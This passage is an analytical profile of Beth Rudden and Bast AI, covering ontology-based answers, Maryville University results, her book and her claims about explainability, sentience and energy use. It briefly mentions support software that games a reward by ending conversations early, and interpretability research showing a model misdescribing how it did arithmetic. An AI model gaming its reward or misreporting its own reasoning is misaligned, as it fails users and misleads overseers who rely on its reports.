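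Software can do only part of this work. *Ethical AI* (2025), a paper that proposes an ontology-based method for assessing AI systems, found the method promising in an example about classifying investors by risk, but listed automation and reasoning with probabilities as challenges. In *Classical and AI-Based Explainability of Ontologies*, Bonik, Tsaousi and colleagues looked for ways to explain a semiconductor ontology because ontologies often remain inaccessible to non-technical users. A doctor, for example, may know that a link in an ontology is wrong but still need a specialist to find and change it.

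### Gaps and traceable mistakes

An ontology can also omit what its users most need, as Bast AI found with its medic assistant. Rudden told The Human Layer that the team had focused on reproducing protocols exactly, but many medics said they already knew the procedures. They wanted to know how to load a stretcher into a Lakota helicopter as opposed to a Black Hawk. The abdominal trauma example is therefore less convincing as a picture of daily use, though a medic might still want to check a rare procedure.

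Rudden deals with gaps in the software's knowledge base by making them visible. When the software finds nothing there, it flags the gap for a person to fix, and it can pass the question to a web search or reply that the subject is out of scope. She described this to Rasmus as "a workflow, not a failure". That may be true for the next user, but the medic with a stretcher and no internet connection still has no answer.

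The flag also depends on the software detecting that something is missing, which is harder when a question is matched to the wrong answer than when it has no answer. Suppose the ontology covers blunt abdominal injuries but not penetrating ones, and links every mention of "abdomen" to the page on blunt injuries. A question about a stab wound to the abdomen would bring up that page with no warning.

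Because Bast AI's answers are fixed, such a mistake would show every medic who asked the same wrong page, complete with its title, edition and version. Rudden's insistence on well-tested sources reduces the risk of errors in the pages themselves, but not the risk that the ontology links to the wrong page. The trace helps mainly after somebody notices the problem, when a reviewer can use it to find the faulty link and see when it was added to the ontology.

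The people who build an ontology decide which distinctions matter, and they may share blind spots. The notes to a podcast by Rudden and Smith propose better ontologies and more diverse input to reduce cultural bias. Rudden's preference for several ontologies over one could also help, if the people who build them don't all come from the same team.

### The evidence for better predictions

Rudden told CanvasRebel that Bast AI's approach "enables a far better prediction than black box models". She gave no figures, and Bast AI does not appear to have published a benchmark or outside evaluation to support the claim. It is unclear what she meant by prediction. Working out what a medic means by "belly wound" could count as one, but displaying an approved procedure isn't a prediction in the usual sense.

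The most specific customer result is from the nursing programme, which Rudden did not name. She told Rasmus that two courses had 50% attrition, and that the project reduced dropout by 30% and avoided $3.2 million in costs. Dropout would have fallen from 50 students in every 100 to 35 if she meant a relative reduction, or to 20 if she meant 30 percentage points. The interview doesn't make clear which she meant or give the number of students.

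Even with an exact figure, the cause would be uncertain. Bast AI spent months studying why the students struggled, then gave them quizzes, analogies, game-show questions and an ontology. Any of these could have helped, as could a change in teaching or in the students who enrolled. Comparing similar students with and without the software would have been more informative, and giving some of them ordinary RAG would have helped isolate the ontology's effect.

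Other companies have released more information about comparable products. Mission Critical Protocols, which supplies clinical protocols to emergency crews, announced a partnership with the air ambulance company Air Methods that covers more than 1,500 clinicians (HMP Global Learning Network, *Mission Critical Protocols and Air Methods Announce Groundbreaking National Partnership*). The partnership shows that the product is being adopted, but not how accurate it is. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) evaluates the usability of software that lets users inspect the sources of a medical summary. Bast AI could run a similar study of its page images.

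The general idea has support well beyond Bast AI. The research firm Forrester argues in *Build Meaning Before Machines* that AI agents need explicit definitions and relationships because they otherwise guess what business data means. Researchers have started to try this in practice. In *Enabling Ethical AI*, McGee, Harvey and colleagues (2025) present a case study of agents that use an ontology to justify decisions. *Ontology-driven context engineering for semantically-aware chatbot responses* compares several ways of supplying a chatbot with an ontology of the Brazilian financial system. This work makes Rudden's approach credible, but its results depend on the ontology and the task, so they don't establish how well Bast AI's software works.

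Semantically Speaking's *Structure Is Not Grounding*, an essay on software design, argues that giving a language model an ontology to read is not enough, and that other software should settle questions of identity and category before the model receives them. Bast AI's fixed answers largely meet that standard because experts choose the page in advance, but its generated answers depend more on the model.

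Bast AI could run a useful test without much difficulty. It could put 200 new questions from working medics, including some about stretchers, to both its own software and a RAG system with the same handbook. Doctors who did not know which system had produced each answer could then count the correct answers, the wrong answers and the questions each system rightly declined to answer.

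## Book, university work and public positions on AI

In May 2023, seven months after launching Bast AI, Rudden published *AI for the Rest of Us* with Phaedra Boinodiris, who leads IBM's trustworthy AI practice. The 153-page book is an introduction to AI for readers in any job, with or without technical skills.

### A book for people outside the industry

The book starts from Rudden's definition of data as an artifact of human experience. If data records what people did, a model can learn only from people whose actions somebody recorded, and its builders will interpret those records through their own experience. Rudden and Boinodiris conclude that many more kinds of people should help build AI. Rudden told the podcast host Mike Palmer that this was her reason for writing the book.

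Suppose a clinic trains software to predict missed appointments, and the records show that patients from one suburb miss twice as many as others. A programmer might have the software double-book those patients' slots. But the receptionist knows that the suburb's first bus arrives at ten, so later appointments would solve the problem. More appointment records wouldn't reveal this, because they don't include the bus timetable.

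The authors want readers to insist on seven qualities in AI: IBM's five pillars, plus accountability and kindness. Kindness is the hardest to test because it has no agreed formula, whereas developers use ratios to measure fairness.

They also want people to be good "parents" to AI. An essay in Cognitive World's *Posts in Beth Rudden* reduces parenting to three steps: replicate what works, measure it and repeat. This depends on choosing the right measure. If a company rewards its support software for short conversations, the software may learn to end them before solving the customer's problem.

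At an event that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation (2023) held that October, Boinodiris said the hardest part of responsible AI was organisational culture, and that the people who write the rules for AI should be as varied as those who build it. Rudden said that explaining a model's data and algorithms was "the most practical way" to get people to adopt AI. ChatGPT is a counterexample, since it had already spread widely even though OpenAI disclosed little about its training data. Her point is stronger for a hospital or bank that must justify its decisions.

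### Two years later

In *AI for the Rest of Us: two years later*, Rudden and Boinodiris write that their predictions came true in "both expected and surprising ways". They don't admit to any specific mistake. They come closest when they note that many organisations still haven't created the jobs the book recommended, but that is a criticism of the organisations.

Their main evidence is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models rivalled more expensive American ones in early 2025. They say it confirms that useful AI doesn't need massive datasets or supercomputers. But according to DeepSeek's technical report, the company trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) of text, using a cluster of 2,048 advanced chips. That was cheap for a leading model, but it still took a very large dataset and far more computing power than an ordinary computer has. A small model that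 sorts a clinic's letters after training on a few thousand examples would support their argument better.

The essay's practical advice is more useful. The authors want organisations to:

- give a team the budget and authority to audit AI models, including those from outside vendors
- write spot-check audits into vendor contracts
- train staff to build and buy AI responsibly
- put someone with real authority in charge of each system, instead of asking interns to run a $1 million project
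- employ "AI janitors" to clean biased data and make models show their work

A hospital, for example, could keep 200 old referrals with known outcomes. Every few months it could run them through a vendor's software without warning and compare the number of errors with a limit in the contract.

The essay also contains Rudden's clearest statement on regulation, that laws are "the floor, not the ceiling". She and Boinodiris warn that AI can be "lawful but awful" and give biased hiring tools as an example. This is a poor example, because they may well break discrimination law. Software that scores office workers on how long they look at their screens would be a better one, since employers can use it legally in many places.

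The authors call for safeguards against bias and irresponsible decisions in AI agents, which act with less human involvement. They don't discuss catastrophic risk. The notes to one episode of Rudden and Smith's podcast list AI as a new "arms race" among the topics, but don't attribute the view to either host.

Two awards listed in Rudden's biographies remain unconfirmed. Women in AI Ethics announced a list of 100 women for 2023 in December 2022. This is consistent with her biography, but the headline doesn't name the women on the list. The only sources for the IBM Academy of Technology award are biographies.

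### A trustee whose company supplied the university

Maryville University, a private university in St. Louis, announced on 8 February 2023 that Rudden had been elected to its board of trustees. She was still on the board in spring 2026, when the university's *Graduate Hooding and Commencement* (2026) listed her among the trustees as "Mary E. Rudden", the name on most of her patents.

Just after joining the board, Rudden gave the university components of products Bast AI was developing, so students could learn to augment their work with AI. The university reported this in *Maryville Magazine Spring/Summer 2023*, in an article that named Bast AI as her company. In the same issue, the university's president, Mark Lombardi, called her "one of the world's experts on ethical AI" and wrote that she was "guiding us on this journey".

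Maryville University had also linked her election to its interest in ontologies, the core technology in Bast AI's products. The announcement incorrectly described ontologies as "language models". Neither the announcement nor the magazine article mentions whether the university paid Bast AI, or whether Rudden stayed out of decisions about the company.

ProPublica's *Maryville University Of St Louis* flags conflict-of-interest transactions in the university's tax filings for the years ending May 2014 and May 2015, but none in those for the years ending May 2023 and May 2024. That doesn't rule out a payment, since universities generally don't have to report business with a trustee's company if it totals $100,000 or less in a year.

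The filings also end just before a project that matters more to Bast AI's reputation. In summer 2024 Maryville gave nursing students an AI "Social Learning Companion" for a course in advanced pathophysiology, and that autumn it added a course on drug treatment. Rudden described to Daniel Rasmus an unnamed nursing programme with two high-attrition courses, which is probably Maryville's. Rudden and Boinodiris write that Bast AI "boosted ROI [return on investment] at Maryville University", but they give no figure and don't mention that Rudden is a trustee there.

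But You.com, which sells AI search and assistants, also takes credit for Maryville's nursing results in *How Maryville University Reduced Nursing Dropouts by 78% with You.com*. The university's own account, in *Maryville Magazine Fall/Winter 2024*, does not name a supplier.

| Account | Fall in attrition | Saving | Supplier credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryville University, summer 2024 | 12% | $1.2 million | None |
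| Maryville University, autumn 2024 | 26% | Not given | None |
| You.com's customer story | 78% | Not given | You.com |
| Rudden's interview with Rasmus, 2026 | 30% | $3.2 million | Bast AI |

The figures may cover different courses or periods, and both companies may have supplied parts of the system. The university compared its summer results with the previous three years, not with similar students who had no companion. About a third of the summer students didn't use the companion. The results are encouraging for AI tutoring at Maryville, but they can't show how much Bast AI contributed.

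### Helping people or watching them

On 3 August 2023, Rudden gave the keynote at the University of Colorado's conference on teaching with technology. The talk, "Harnessing the Power of AI", covered AI's uses in teaching and the danger that surveillance would harm students' privacy and academic freedom, according to the University of Colorado's *Announcing COLTT 2023 Keynote Speaker Beth Rudden* (2023). In an interview with CU Connections before the event, she explained her views using the three principles she had taught at IBM.

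Rudden's first position is that AI should augment people. She objected to software that measures how busy or attentive someone is, or infers emotions from a face, because it is designed to control people. She preferred software that could help a teacher prepare 30 individual lesson plans or tell the teacher, "Aisha needs some extra attention today."

Rudden's own example shows how hard it is to separate helpful software from the kind she dislikes. To detect that Aisha needs attention, the software has to monitor her work or behaviour, much as the kind Rudden dislikes does. The difference is who sees the result and what they can do with it. A private note to a teacher could help Aisha, but it could count against her later if it were kept in a permanent file.

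Another objection, an economic one, is that good design can't guarantee that AI will do what Rudden described to Maryville University: "We're augmenting people, not replacing them." If AI let a tutor who used to support 30 students support 60, the university could use the same software to give every student twice as much help or to dismiss half its tutors.

### Who owns an insight

Rudden's second principle is that data and insight belong to their creators. She told CU Connections that both what people type into an AI system and the answers they get belong to "the user and the community, not corporations". Her argument is partly about trust. In her interview with Maryville University, she imagined ordinary people owning AI that runs on their own data.

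Rudden's aim is difficult to achieve because data often has several creators. When a nurse records a patient's blood pressure, the patient, the nurse and the hospital all have some claim to the record. If software then finds a warning sign by comparing 10,000 such records, no single patient created that insight. Giving each patient a veto could prevent useful research, while letting the hospital decide alone would defeat her aim.

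Her mention of the community suggests a solution, because a group can agree on rules for data that no member owns alone. Rudden and Smith cite Māori language technology as a model of community-led AI. The model works best when the community is easy to identify and can make decisions together. A hospital's patients usually meet neither condition.

### What researchers can explain

Rudden's third principle is that all algorithmic processes should be explainable and transparent. She told CU Connections that people often call this impossible, "but it's not", if developers combine mathematics with the analysis of language and meaning. She is right about Bast AI's fixed answers, because a person chose each link between a question and a page. Large language models are much harder to explain, because researchers can see every number in the calculation but struggle to work out what billions of them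 do together.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built a more readable approximation of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced which of its parts influenced an answer. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first represented Texas and then reached Austin. When they replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which is strong evidence that the model actually used this step.

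They also found that the model's explanations of how it reached an answer can be wrong. To add 36 and 59, it estimated the total along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When they asked how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their work shows that researchers can explain some steps in some answers, which is well short of explaining every algorithmic process. Rudden's best reply is to keep important decisions out of the language model, as Bast AI does with medical procedures. This avoids relying on processes nobody can fully explain, but it doesn't make them explainable.

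### Sentience and education

Rudden told CU Connections that AI is not "something that has sentience", the capacity to feel. She gave little argument for this, though she described language models as software that generates a "statistical mean". Knowing how software produces text doesn't settle whether it feels anything, just as describing a brain as cells that exchange signals doesn't show that a person feels nothing.

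In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues compared AI systems with scientific theories of consciousness. They concluded that no system of the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the theories' criteria. Rudden's statement was therefore reasonable in 2023, but it may not hold for every later system. Her practical advice doesn't depend on whether software can feel, because a student who submits an essay with an invented source is responsible for the mistake either way.

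Rudden puts education first among the remedies for AI's problems. She said it "could solve the AI issues of today", because people who understand probability are less likely to trust a confident answer. She and Boinodiris have since called for a billion more AI-literate people, and in 2025 Rudden spoke on the subject at a conference of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

As an exercise, Rudden recommends asking ChatGPT questions about yourself and looking for mistakes. This worked well in 2023, when the mistakes were often obvious. With a better model it could backfire, because a student who sees several correct answers may then trust an incorrect one.

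Education also doesn't necessarily give people the power to act on what they know. A job applicant may understand how hiring software can be biased and still have no way to inspect the program that rejected her. She needs a legal right to an explanation, or an employer that audits its software. Rudden recognises this in her own advice on audits and contracts, so her claim that education could solve the problem goes too far.

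### New York's electricity

Rudden told CU Connections that buyers of AI ignore its environmental impact. She said one training cycle for ChatGPT "uses all the electricity of New York City for an entire month".

New York City uses roughly 50,000 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity a year, or about 4,200 GWh a month. David Patterson and colleagues estimated in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) that training GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind the first ChatGPT, took 1.287 GWh. In 2025, MIT Technology Review put the figure for training the much larger GPT-4 at 50 GWh.

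| Training run | Electricity | Time New York City takes to use it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.287 GWh | About 14 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 50 GWh | About nine hours |
| Rudden's claim | About 4,200 GWh | One month |

Her figure is therefore more than 80 times too high for GPT-4 and more than 3,000 times too high for GPT-3. The estimates are uncertain, but by far too little to explain the difference. She gave no source for the number, although in the same interview she urged teachers to demand to know where AI output comes from. Her broader point about cost doesn't depend on the comparison, since a company can ask a vendor how much electricity its system uses for training and for answering questions each day.
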